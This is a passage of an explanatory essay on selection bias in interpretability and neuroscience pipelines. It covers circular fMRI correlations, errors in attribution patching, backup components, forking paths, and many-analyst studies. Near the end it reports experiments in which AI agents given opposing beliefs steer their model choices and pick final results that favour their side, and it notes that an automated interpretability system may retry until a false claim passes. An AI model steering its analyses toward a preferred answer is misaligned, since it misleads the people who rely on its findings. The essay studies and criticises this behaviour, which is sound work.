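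Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had computed their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 of those articles, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the behavioural measure, kept the voxels above a threshold, and used the same data to compute the correlation they reported for those voxels. Of the 78 correlations above the ceiling, 66 came from analyses of this kind.

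### What the replies disputed

Hardly anyone defended the correlations themselves. Lazar, a statistician, noted in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion”* (2009) that the problem was a type of selection bias, neither new nor unique to fMRI. In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), Nichols and Poline called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on sound methods for deciding whether an effect exists.

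Lieberman, Berkman and Wager made the fullest defence in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that a search of the whole brain is a single test, corrected for the number of voxels, and that the correlations reported afterwards only describe what it found. This argument supports the claim that some correlation exists, but not the reported size. In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”* (2009), Vul and colleagues pointed to articles that did rely on the size. One compared a circular correlation with an ordinary one and concluded that brain activity explained nearly five times as much of the variation as a questionnaire did.

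Only one reanalysis showed how much difference the correction made. A correlation of about 0.81 dropped to about 0.56 when the researchers used separate scanning runs for selection and measurement, so the variance explained fell from 66% to 31%.

The noise simulation in the original article also drew criticism, which was right that the simulation had too many independent data points but exaggerated the excess. Vul and colleagues had simulated 1,000 experiments, each with ten subjects and 10,000 independent voxels, and had got very high correlations from pure noise. Slides from the NIH, the US medical research agency, put the number of independent data points at 100 million, against about 10,000 in a real fMRI study, where neighbouring voxels resemble each other. But 100 million is the total across all 1,000 simulated experiments. Each experiment had 100,000 data points, about ten times the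 realistic number.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but attributed this mostly to small samples. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.4, and a study tests 20 people in ten brain regions with a threshold of $p < 0.005$. The regions are chosen in advance, so the analysis isn't circular. But with 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be significant, so every significant result is an overestimate. In Yarkoni's simulation, the significant correlations averaged 0.69, and only 13% of tests detected the effect. A stricter threshold makes the inflation worse, because passing it takes more luck.

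The two explanations are compatible because the size of the winner's noise depends both on $\sigma$, which is large in small samples, and on how many candidates are compared, which is large when researchers search the whole brain. Vul and colleagues made much the same point in their reply, comparing a circular analysis to a very large file drawer of unpublished failures inside a single study.

Interpretability researchers can enlarge their samples much more easily than researchers who scan people's brains, because a template can generate thousands of prompts in a moment. How much the extra prompts help depends on how varied they are. A thousand more prompt pairs built from the six names that Kramár and colleagues used would reveal little about how a head treats a seventh name.

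### When a filter does no harm

Not every filter inflates what follows. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, studied chains with two stages, a filter and then a statistical test of the survivors. Let $U$ be the filter's score for a candidate and $T$ the test's score. The false-positive rate stays correct if the two are independent for candidates with no real effect:

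$$P(T \ge t \mid U \ge u) = P(T \ge t) \quad \text{under the null hypothesis}$$

A null candidate that has passed such a filter is no more likely to pass the test than any other null candidate. The chain then helps, because a researcher who tests fewer candidates can correct less severely for the number of tests, and so detects more true effects. But Bourgon and colleagues also showed that some combinations of filter and test in published work break this condition and produce too many false positives.

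A minimum activity level is one interpretability filter that meets this condition. Before testing whether latents respond differently to deceptive and honest prompts, a researcher drops every latent that is active on fewer than, say, 20 of the 100 prompts, without looking at the labels. The test then shuffles the labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. If a latent has nothing to do with deception, every assignment of the labels is equally likely, and its activity count is the same under all of them. The count therefore doesn't help predict whether such a latent will pass the test.

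The latents that this filter removes were unlikely to pass the test anyway. If a latent is active on only two prompts, both will have the same label about half the time by luck, so dropping it doesn't weaken the test.

Suppose that the researcher builds the noise detector from the 20 latents with the highest activity instead of the highest correlations, then matches their signs to the labels as before. Accuracy on the same 100 prompts is still about 64%, because choosing 20 signs to fit the data is also a small selection. But this time ordinary cross-validation of the last stage correctly gives about 50%, because the test prompts' labels weren't used to choose the latents.

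Attribution patching followed by activation patching on the same prompt pairs does not meet the condition. Attribution patching estimates the effect that activation patching measures, so the two scores share most of their noise. Suppose 1,000 components help on some prompts and hurt on others, with a true average effect of zero, and the estimates and exact effects have a correlation of 0.9 across prompt pairs. A researcher keeps the ten components with the highest estimates and patches them exactly, calling an effect significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. About eight of the ten will pass this test, though only one null component in 20 should. If the researcher uses new prompt pairs for the exact patching, the two scores no longer share this noise and the pass rate falls to one in 20.

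In other chains it is harder to tell whether the filter and the test are independent. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that the two can look unrelated and still be dependent, for instance if one uses the sum of two responses and the other their difference. In OpenAI's persona study, the comparison and steering stages measured different quantities, but on the same questions. The steering and tuning stages both scored misaligned answers, so those two stages are clearly not independent. The finalists' scores are therefore probably somewhat too high, but this doesn't mean that any of their effects is false.

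If the chain depends on labels, a researcher can check for inflation by shuffling the labels and rerunning every stage, as Ambroise and McLachlan did with the colon samples. The noise detector would still score about 94% on shuffled labels.

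## What an early filter discards

Later stages can remove items that a filter kept by mistake, but they can't recover the ones it discarded. Exact patching identifies the unimportant components on attribution patching's short list, but it doesn't test the components left off the list, so the results don't show whether any of those were important.

### How misses add up

A stage's recall is the share of true candidates that it keeps. If $A_j$ means that a true candidate passes stage $j$, the recall of a three-stage chain is

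$$P(A_1 A_2 A_3) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\,P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2)$$

Suppose 100 components contribute to a behaviour, and each of three stages would keep 80 of them if applied on its own. If the stages miss components independently, about 51 reach the end of the chain, since $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. The number rises to 80 if all three stages miss the same 20 components, and falls to 40 if each stage misses a different 20.

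When attribution patching and activation patching are run on the same prompts, they share most of their noise and tend to miss the same components, so using both loses few more than using one. Using new prompts for the second stage keeps the first stage's noise from inflating the scores of the components that passed it, but it also makes each true component more likely to be missed by chance at one stage or the other. Looser cut-offs reduce the loss in either case, but leave more candidates for the later stages to test. If three independent stages each keep 95% of the true components, together they keep 86%.

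Researchers can't work out recall from the survivors alone, because a chain that ends with 40 confirmed components looks the same whether the network had 50 or 100 to find.

### Why attribution patching misses components

Let $\delta$ be the change that a patch makes to a component's activation. The exact effect is then a series whose first term is the attribution patching estimate:

$$I(n) = \underbrace{\delta^{\top} \nabla L}_{\hat{I}(n)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

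Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the output measure at the clean activation, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The estimate is too low when the slope at the clean activation is small but the full patch has a large effect. Kramár and colleagues found two common ways this happens.

Saturated attention is one case where a straight-line estimate can miss a large effect. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its score relative to the others. The curve is almost flat at both ends. If $s$ is 6 on the clean prompt and the patch lowers it to −2, the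 weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, which is more than 40 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and using the straight-line approximation only for the steps after that. In the example, the calculation then uses the true drop of 0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes of the model.

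The filter can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A component affects the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is +5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If attribution patching overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

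The repair, GradDrop, repeats the gradient calculation once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect runs through a single later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5.0, blocking the component's own layer gives zero, and the other ten runs give 0.05 each. The result is 5.5/11 = 0.5. It equals the true effect only by coincidence, but the component moves well up the ranking.

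Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the open model Pythia-12B. It most clearly corrected the rankings of three neurons. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so its indirect effects may have cancelled each other. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs.

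### Correcting for the rest of the network

Syed and colleagues had found signs of a broader problem before these repairs. They compared attribution patching's estimates with the exact effects for the connections of a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large on average. Attribution patching still recovered known circuits better overall than a slower automated search. They recommended running attribution patching first and then applying the slower search to the connections it keeps, which improved the results on the documentation task.

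Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

Their own correction adds the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, computed through the whole downstream network. This takes one extra backward run per component, because it needs only the product $H\delta$, not the full matrix $H$. For large patches, they split the change into several small steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

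| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The patches on Pythia-410M are so large that a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. Neither version helps much on factual recall, so a filter for that task would still rank components by very rough estimates.

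The number of steps matters for the saturated attention weight. The one-step correction raises the estimated drop from 0.02 to only 0.10, while the true drop is 0.88, because the curve is nearly flat at the start and has little curvature there. With five steps, the estimate is 0.92.

For example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small detects repeated names and ranks 7th by its exact effect on the indirect object task. Attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who keeps the top 20 would discard it. The one-step correction moves it up to 12th.

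Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides the second-order term by the estimate, so a component with a small estimate and strong curvature gets a high score. This makes the score useful for finding false negatives. The head in layer 4 scores 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

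The verified components are selected from the top of the list, so their errors don't represent those of the discarded estimates. When Zhang and colleagues shifted all the unverified estimates by the median error of the verified ones, the overall error rose in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled on two of the three tasks with Gemma-2-9B.

The same experiments suggest that the losses can be small when the goal is modest. With about 256 exact measurements per layer of 14,336 neurons, ordinary verification found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects in Gemma-2-9B. The risk is greater for someone who wants a complete list or can verify only a few components.

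### Putting a bound on the largest miss

Kramár and colleagues also offer a way to check the discarded set without patching its members one at a time. The researcher patches random combinations of many members and works out from the results how large any single member's effect could be.

1. Set aside the components with the highest estimates, for example the top 1,024.
2. Draw a random subset of the rest, including each component with a small probability $p$, such as 1% or 3%. Pick a prompt pair, patch the whole subset at once, and record the change in output.
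3. Repeat this many times. For each component, subtract the average change in runs that left it out, $\bar{i}_-$, from the average in runs that included it, $\bar{i}_+$. The difference estimates that component's own effect.
4. Choose a threshold $\theta$ and test, for each component, the hypothesis that its effect is at least $\theta$ in size, using the statistic

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{i}_+ - \bar{i}_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/m_+ + s_-^2/m_-}}$$

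where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations of the two groups of runs and $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the numbers of runs.

5. Take the largest p-value among all the components, and find the lowest $\theta$ at which it stays below 1%. That $\theta$ is a 99% upper confidence bound on the largest missed effect.

The researcher reverses the usual hypothesis by assuming that the filter missed a large effect, then tries to reject that assumption. Testing thousands of components normally requires a correction because one lucky result can produce a false discovery. No correction is needed here because the researcher can claim the bound only if every component passes.

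Every run provides information about all the discarded components, so the method can take far less computation than patching each one. But the bound never reaches zero. With about 36,000 discarded components, the largest difference due to chance is roughly four standard errors, and the 99% requirement adds another 2.3. Halving the bound takes four times as many runs. In one of Kramár and colleagues' tests, the bound levelled off fairly early at the size of the largest real miss, while in another, where there was no large miss, it kept falling as they added runs.

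The method assumes that the effect of patching a set is roughly the sum of its members' individual effects. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for component $n$ is off by $p \sum_{n'} \sigma_{nn'}$, where $\sigma_{nn'}$ is the extra effect of patching $n$ and $n'$ together. Keeping $p$ small limits this bias. The test also assumes that the measured changes roughly follow a bell curve. Kramár and colleagues inspected the changes and found this mostly true. They suggest a bootstrap test, which resamples the measured runs, as a more reliable alternative that takes more compute.

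The bound applies to average effects over the chosen prompts, with the top components left in place. It can miss a component that matters only for one name or only after a top component is removed.

### Backup components

Some components do nothing until another one fails. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again with those heads disabled and picked out eight others that had taken over. Four closely resembled the original name movers, and the rest behaved in various other ways. They suspected that training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had caused this backup behavior, but did not test the idea.

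A better estimate of the ordinary patching effect would not find a fully dormant backup. Consider a network whose output is

$$Y = A + (1 - A)B$$

with $A = B = 1$. Setting $B$ to zero leaves the output at 1, and the gradient with respect to $B$ is $1 - A = 0$. Exact patching and attribution patching both correctly give $B$ a score of zero, the same as a component that plays no part at all. If $A$ is set to zero instead, the output equals $B$, which now determines everything.

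*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast as a search method. It removes each candidate twice, once with the main components in place and once without them, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. The paper tests this on the three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so chance is 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model, a version of attribution patching with GradDrop, reached 0.665. Scoring heads only after removing the name movers reached at most 0.767, and comparing the two conditions reached 0.941.

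As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, which damaged the model about as much. The AUC fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. They also measured how far a circuit's response to losing the name movers differs from the full model's. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit cut this gap from 0.47 to 0.24.

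The evidence outside this well-studied case is weaker. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on other prompts and mechanisms, but the average correlation was only about 0.12. The method also needs a list of main components to remove, so if an earlier filter has discarded one, the researcher won't know to look for its backup.

Some circuits have no strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is animate, removed the circuit it had found and ran the same search on what remained. In all four models, the best new circuit had near-zero faithfulness. This rules out a compact backup that the same method could detect, but a backup spread over many connections, or one that works on other kinds of prompts, could still exist.

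### When one circuit contains two mechanisms

Discovery methods usually average each connection's score over all the prompts before applying the cut-off. A connection with an effect of 1.0 on 5% of prompts and none on the rest then scores 0.05, below one with an effect of 0.1 on every prompt. A filter can therefore discard a mechanism that is essential for a minority of prompts. Even when both connections pass the cut-off, the average doesn't show which prompts each one affects.

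Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing tasks. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits using addition prompts, entity binding prompts, or half of each, and kept the top 5% of connections each time. Faithfulness here is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

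| Prompts used for discovery | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit fails on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. This suggests that the model does not have a single mechanism for the two tasks, though a researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily conclude that it does.

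The same thing may happen within what researchers regard as one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and found a circuit for each. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, checking whether each circuit also worked on the other variant. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one model, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth. The 7 pairs are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms, because when only one circuit transfers, one mechanism may contain the other.

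They fix this by grouping the prompts before averaging. They compute attribution scores for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns, and search for a circuit in each cluster. This separated the mixed tasks completely. In the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, clustering mostly put the two variants into different clusters, and in 4 of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly specialised. The same number of random groups produced a boundary in 2. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

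For variants of a single task, Rai and colleagues also set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which they knew but a researcher studying a new behaviour wouldn't. Because the clusters come from attribution scores, errors in those scores affect the clusters too. If saturated attention hides the connections that distinguish two mechanisms, prompts that rely on different mechanisms can end up in the same cluster.

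## How choices made after seeing results add to the selection

Researchers add to the selection when they choose a filter's score, cut-off or data after seeing some results, instead of writing these down before running the filter. Papers rarely list such choices as stages of the pipeline, so readers can't count them.

### One test can still be a selected test

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a result can be selected even if the researcher ran only one analysis. Let $y$ be the data, $T$ a test, and $\varphi$ the choices that go into it, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. They distinguish four procedures:

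| Procedure | Notation |
|---|---|
| The only possible test | $T(y)$ |
| One test, with choices fixed before seeing the data | $T(y; \varphi)$ |
| One test, with choices that depend on the data | $T(y; \varphi(y))$ |
| Many tests, with the best one reported | $T(y; \varphi_{\text{best}}(y))$ |

Researchers who run only one test can still have a multiple-comparisons problem if they didn't fix the test's details in advance. If other data would have led them to another test, the usual 5% false-positive rate no longer holds. Researchers who are told they have this problem tend to take it as an accusation of fishing, or p-hacking, which means running many tests and reporting the best. They reply that they ran only one test, and Gelman and Loken believe them.

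For example, suppose that an attention head has no effect on a behaviour, and a researcher measures its apparent effect on prompts from ten templates. They plot the ten averages, see that one stands out, think of a good reason why the head should matter for that template, and test only that one. If the averages are independent and equally noisy, the template that stands out is also the one most likely to pass. The chance of a false positive is therefore the chance that at least one of the ten would have passed:

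$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If the researcher had picked the template before making the plot, the rate would have been 5%. In practice it is often somewhere in between, depending on how closely the things a researcher looks at are related to the test.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 psychology paper by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women were three times more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test that one hypothesis, but a difference in red alone, or in pink alone, would also have fitted their theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. In the same journal that year, another team with a similar theory compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If Beall and Tracy's data from the early days had not fitted their theory, they could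 have adopted the other team's rule and truthfully said that they were following the literature.

Decisions about how to clean the data can also add to the selection. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman sees little difference between these decisions and choices of analysis, since both can depend on the data.

Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for what they would have done with data they never saw, because a p-value depends on those hypothetical choices. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the study were repeated with no real effect, so calculating it requires knowing what the researchers would have done each time.

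A researcher could also accept that different data would have led to a different paper, but argue that a paper should report what its authors found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this reply, but point out that it gives up the p-value as evidence. They also say that the problem is small when real differences and samples are large and measurement is precise. This is true of some interpretability results. For example, if removing one head destroys a behaviour on thousands of varied prompts, a few flexible choices are unlikely to explain the result.

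### How quickly small freedoms add up

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) call such choices researcher degrees of freedom in *False-Positive Psychology*, where they simulate four common ones. Each simulated experiment compares groups of 20 people, with no true difference between the groups. They draw 15,000 samples and count a false positive whenever at least one of the allowed analyses gives a p-value below 0.05.

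| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| A. Test either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 people per group if the first test fails, then test again | 7.7% |
| C. Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
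| All four | 60.7% |

Even with a stricter threshold of 0.01, all four choices together gave a false positive rate of 21.5%. Checking more often also raises the rate. A researcher who starts with ten people per group, tests after adding each further person per group, and stops at significance or at 50 per group gets a false positive 22% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues then used this freedom in a real experiment. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song. After they adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, Simmons and colleagues found that the students who had heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than those who had heard the control song ($p = 0.040$).

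The simulated rates describe a researcher who tries every allowed analysis. They are also upper limits for a researcher who looks at the data and then runs only one of those analyses, because this researcher would reach the full rate only by always choosing a passing test when one exists.

### A path through an interpretability study

Interpretability researchers have many of the same freedoms. They can switch between output measures, as psychologists switch between outcomes, or add prompts until an effect looks clear. They also have freedoms that psychologists lack, such as choosing which layer to study.

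In an invented study, a researcher suspects that a chat model tracks whether the user is an expert and gives experts more technical answers. The researcher writes 100 pairs of medical questions and 100 pairs of legal ones. The two prompts in each pair differ only in whether the user is a professional or a layperson.

| Choice | What the researcher sees | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt set | Answers change on medical questions but hardly on legal ones | Keep the medical pairs |
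| Corruption | Adding noise to the word "doctor" makes the answers incoherent | Replace it with "patient" instead |
| Metric | The probability of a technical term barely moves, but its logit rises clearly relative to a plain one | Use the logit difference |
| Layer | Patching has its largest effect at layer 14 and a smaller peak at layer 9 | Study the latents at layer 14 |
| Cut-off | 31 latents score above 0.1 and 8 score above 0.2, and the 8 are easier to describe | Set the cut-off at 0.2 |
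| Latents shown | Five of the 8 respond to medical or academic language | Show those five |
| Steering strength | Strength 4 does little, 8 makes answers more technical, and 12 produces gibberish | Report strength 8 |

The paper then reports that five latents in layer 14 represent the user's expertise, and that steering with them makes answers more technical. The researcher has a sensible reason for each step and may never feel that they are choosing between results. But if the legal questions had worked and the medical ones had not, the paper would have been about legal expertise. Three possible prompt sets (medical, legal or both), three strengths and two options for each of the other five choices give $3 \times 3 \times 2^5 = 288$ specifications, and the researcher has run only one of them from start to finish.

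Some of these choices do more damage than others. The researcher changed the corruption because the answers had become incoherent, which would be a reason to change it whether or not the hypothesis was true. Changing the metric was worse, because they did it after seeing that the new one showed a larger effect. Choosing which latents to show was worse still, because they picked the five whose descriptions fitted the hypothesis and then presented those descriptions as evidence for it. Readers who saw the other three might reasonably conclude that the cut-off had caught a mixture of things.

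As with a filter, a choice made after looking at the data does no harm if what the researcher looked at is unrelated to the final score when there is no real effect. For example, the software in the CircuitKIT study of refusals dropped prompt pairs whose tokens didn't line up, which it could check without measuring any component's effect.

Many interpretability papers report no p-values, so these choices don't break any formal guarantee of a 5% false-positive rate. Readers still have to judge whether an effect is larger than they would expect from studying a model without the claimed mechanism. If they assume that the researcher fixed all seven choices beforehand, they will underestimate how large an effect chance could produce and find the result more impressive than they should.

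### Many analysts, one data set

Several studies have shown how much results can depend on such choices by giving many researchers the same data and question. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known 2018 study in which Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. No two teams used the same model specification.

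In brain imaging, 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same fMRI data set, and no two chose the same workflow. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the teams reported a significant result. For each of three others, only 5.7% did, and for the remaining five the share ranged from 21.4% to 37.1%. Teams sometimes reached different answers even when their brain maps were highly correlated at an intermediate stage of the analysis. Combining the teams' maps still gave a significant consensus about which regions were active.

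In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced 1,253 models with numerical results, no two of them identical, and the effects ranged from large negative to large positive. The organisers coded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, but more than 95% of the variation in results remained unexplained. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted what they found.

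These teams had to submit an analysis plan before running their models, and everyone who finished became a co-author whatever their result. People adjusting an analysis until it gave the answer they wanted therefore can't be the only reason the teams disagreed. Their disagreement shows how many different answers defensible analyses can give. Learning how a researcher moves among those analyses after seeing results requires observing the researcher while they do it.

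### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, did this with AI agents, whose every attempt they could record. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects attitudes to the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body-mass index. For each question, they wrote short descriptions of two scientists with opposing beliefs and gave each description to 20 agents, for a total of 160 agents.

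The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Miao and colleagues gave all the agents working on a question the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and didn't ask any of them to look for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results available when it planned the next round. It then picked one of its 100 models as its main finding.

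In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between them grew from round 1 to round 10, which Miao and colleagues call exploration, and grew again when the agents picked a final model, which they call selection. Both added substantially to the gap on every question.

The immigration data came from the same survey programme that the 73 teams had used. The two groups of agents differed by 2.0 percentage points in their final estimates of how much welfare support changes with each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Among 42 of the human teams, those with pro- and anti-immigration views differed by 2.8 points. This is compatible with the earlier finding that beliefs barely predicted results, because two groups can differ on average while most of the variation lies within each group. The gap in statistical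 significance was far larger between the agent groups, at 5.7 units of the Z statistic, than between the human groups, at 0.6.

In the logs, two agents with opposing beliefs both found that simple regressions linked immigration to slightly lower support for welfare. They responded differently, though either response would look reasonable in a paper. The anti-immigration agent took the result as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate and planned to control for them.

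The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Estimates tended to be positive when models used the flow of new migrants and negative when they used the stock of foreign-born residents. The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. More generally, the choices each side favoured tended to give results that supported its position, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

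Miao and colleagues tested whether choices alone could produce a gap by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any link with attitudes to welfare. Even without that link, opposing agents reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points. This is less than half the gap on the real data, so the real data probably made it easier for them to diverge.

Checking the final reports did little to expose the problem. An AI reviewer based on another company's model checked for major methodological errors and passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). All the gaps above come from reports that passed. Pass rates did not differ significantly between the two sides of any question. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields examined 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The reviewers saw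 a summary of the reported model, but not the other 99 models. Miao and colleagues propose a score called the m-value that compares a reported result with the whole range of defensible ones.

Two features of the experiment may have enlarged the gap. The descriptions told agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible and important, and every round began with a reminder to recall their perspective. The gap was near zero in round 1 despite the reminder, so the reminder has little effect before agents have results to react to. It may have had more effect in later rounds, and running the experiment without reminders would help to show how much they contributed.

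Bertran and colleagues found that belief had a weaker influence across about 5,000 runs on three other data sets. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible only modestly changed how often they supported it. Instructions to seek confirmation had a much larger effect. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among agents encouraged to search as p-hackers do than among those told that the hypothesis was implausible. Belief alone may have mattered less in this study because the agents did not have to fit 100 models over ten rounds.

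Review may also fail to reduce disagreement when agents can revise their work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of the estimates. The spread fell sharply when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. Agents that agree after reading the same examples provide little independent evidence that their answer is right.

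### When an AI system chooses the interpretability methods

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can carry out a study like the invented one by itself. Given a topic, its agents propose a hypothesis, choose among 32 interpretability methods, run experiments, check the results and revise. According to its method library, researchers often use quick scores to narrow the candidates before exact interventions, so the system has guidance for building chained pipelines as well as for choosing their parts.

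Results can influence the agent's choices in two places. The first is the method library, whose instructions let the agent change the settings or switch to another method when an analysis is "unsuccessful". But if a probe finds nothing because the model doesn't contain what the probe was meant to detect, the analysis has succeeded. An agent that treats this result as a failure will keep trying until some method gives a positive result.

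The other is the checking stage. A verification agent tests whether supported conclusions hold up under other methods, data sets or models, which is more than many human studies do. If a conclusion fails, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again, until the result is robust enough or it reaches its revision limit. A false claim can therefore get several chances to pass. If it had a 10% chance of passing each of five independent attempts, it would have a 41% chance of passing at least once.

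Some findings remain credible despite these risks. In one case study, Mechanist steered Evo2, a model that generates DNA, toward proteins with more helical structure. It tried a range of strengths and chose 8, because stronger steering produced many invalid sequences. Average predicted helical content rose from 43.8% to 56.6% over 900 sequences, while steering with a random latent gave 43.2%. Choosing the strength after seeing the results may have inflated the increase a little, but probably doesn't explain most of it. In a separate steering test, Mechanist set the strength on held-out data, which avoids this problem.

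Wang, Fang and colleagues tested Mechanist's reliability by giving it the main claims of 16 recent papers, without the papers, and asking it to design and run experiments to check them. Three human experts gave it average scores of 83% to 92% on data use, design, execution and analysis, higher than two other AI systems. Part of the score depended on whether its conclusion matched the original paper's or gave a plausible reason for the difference. Most of the claims are probably true, since they came from published research, so a system that found support for every claim could do well on that part. The test doesn't measure how often Mechanist would confirm a false claim.

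The experiment with opposing beliefs gives some reason to expect a similar problem in Mechanist, whose agents also see results before making their next choice and start from a hypothesis, which could influence them much as an assigned belief does. But the size of the effect in survey regressions may not predict its size in neural networks, where the choices are different. Running Mechanist several times and comparing the answers would help only partly, because Gao and Xiao found that each family of AI models had stable preferences for particular measures, so runs on the same model could repeat the same choices.

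Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, explain why the missing false-positive rate matters so much. Let $\gamma$ be the chance that one analysis looks convincing when there is nothing to find. If a system makes $m$ independent attempts and reports the best, that chance becomes

$$1 - (1-\gamma)^m$$

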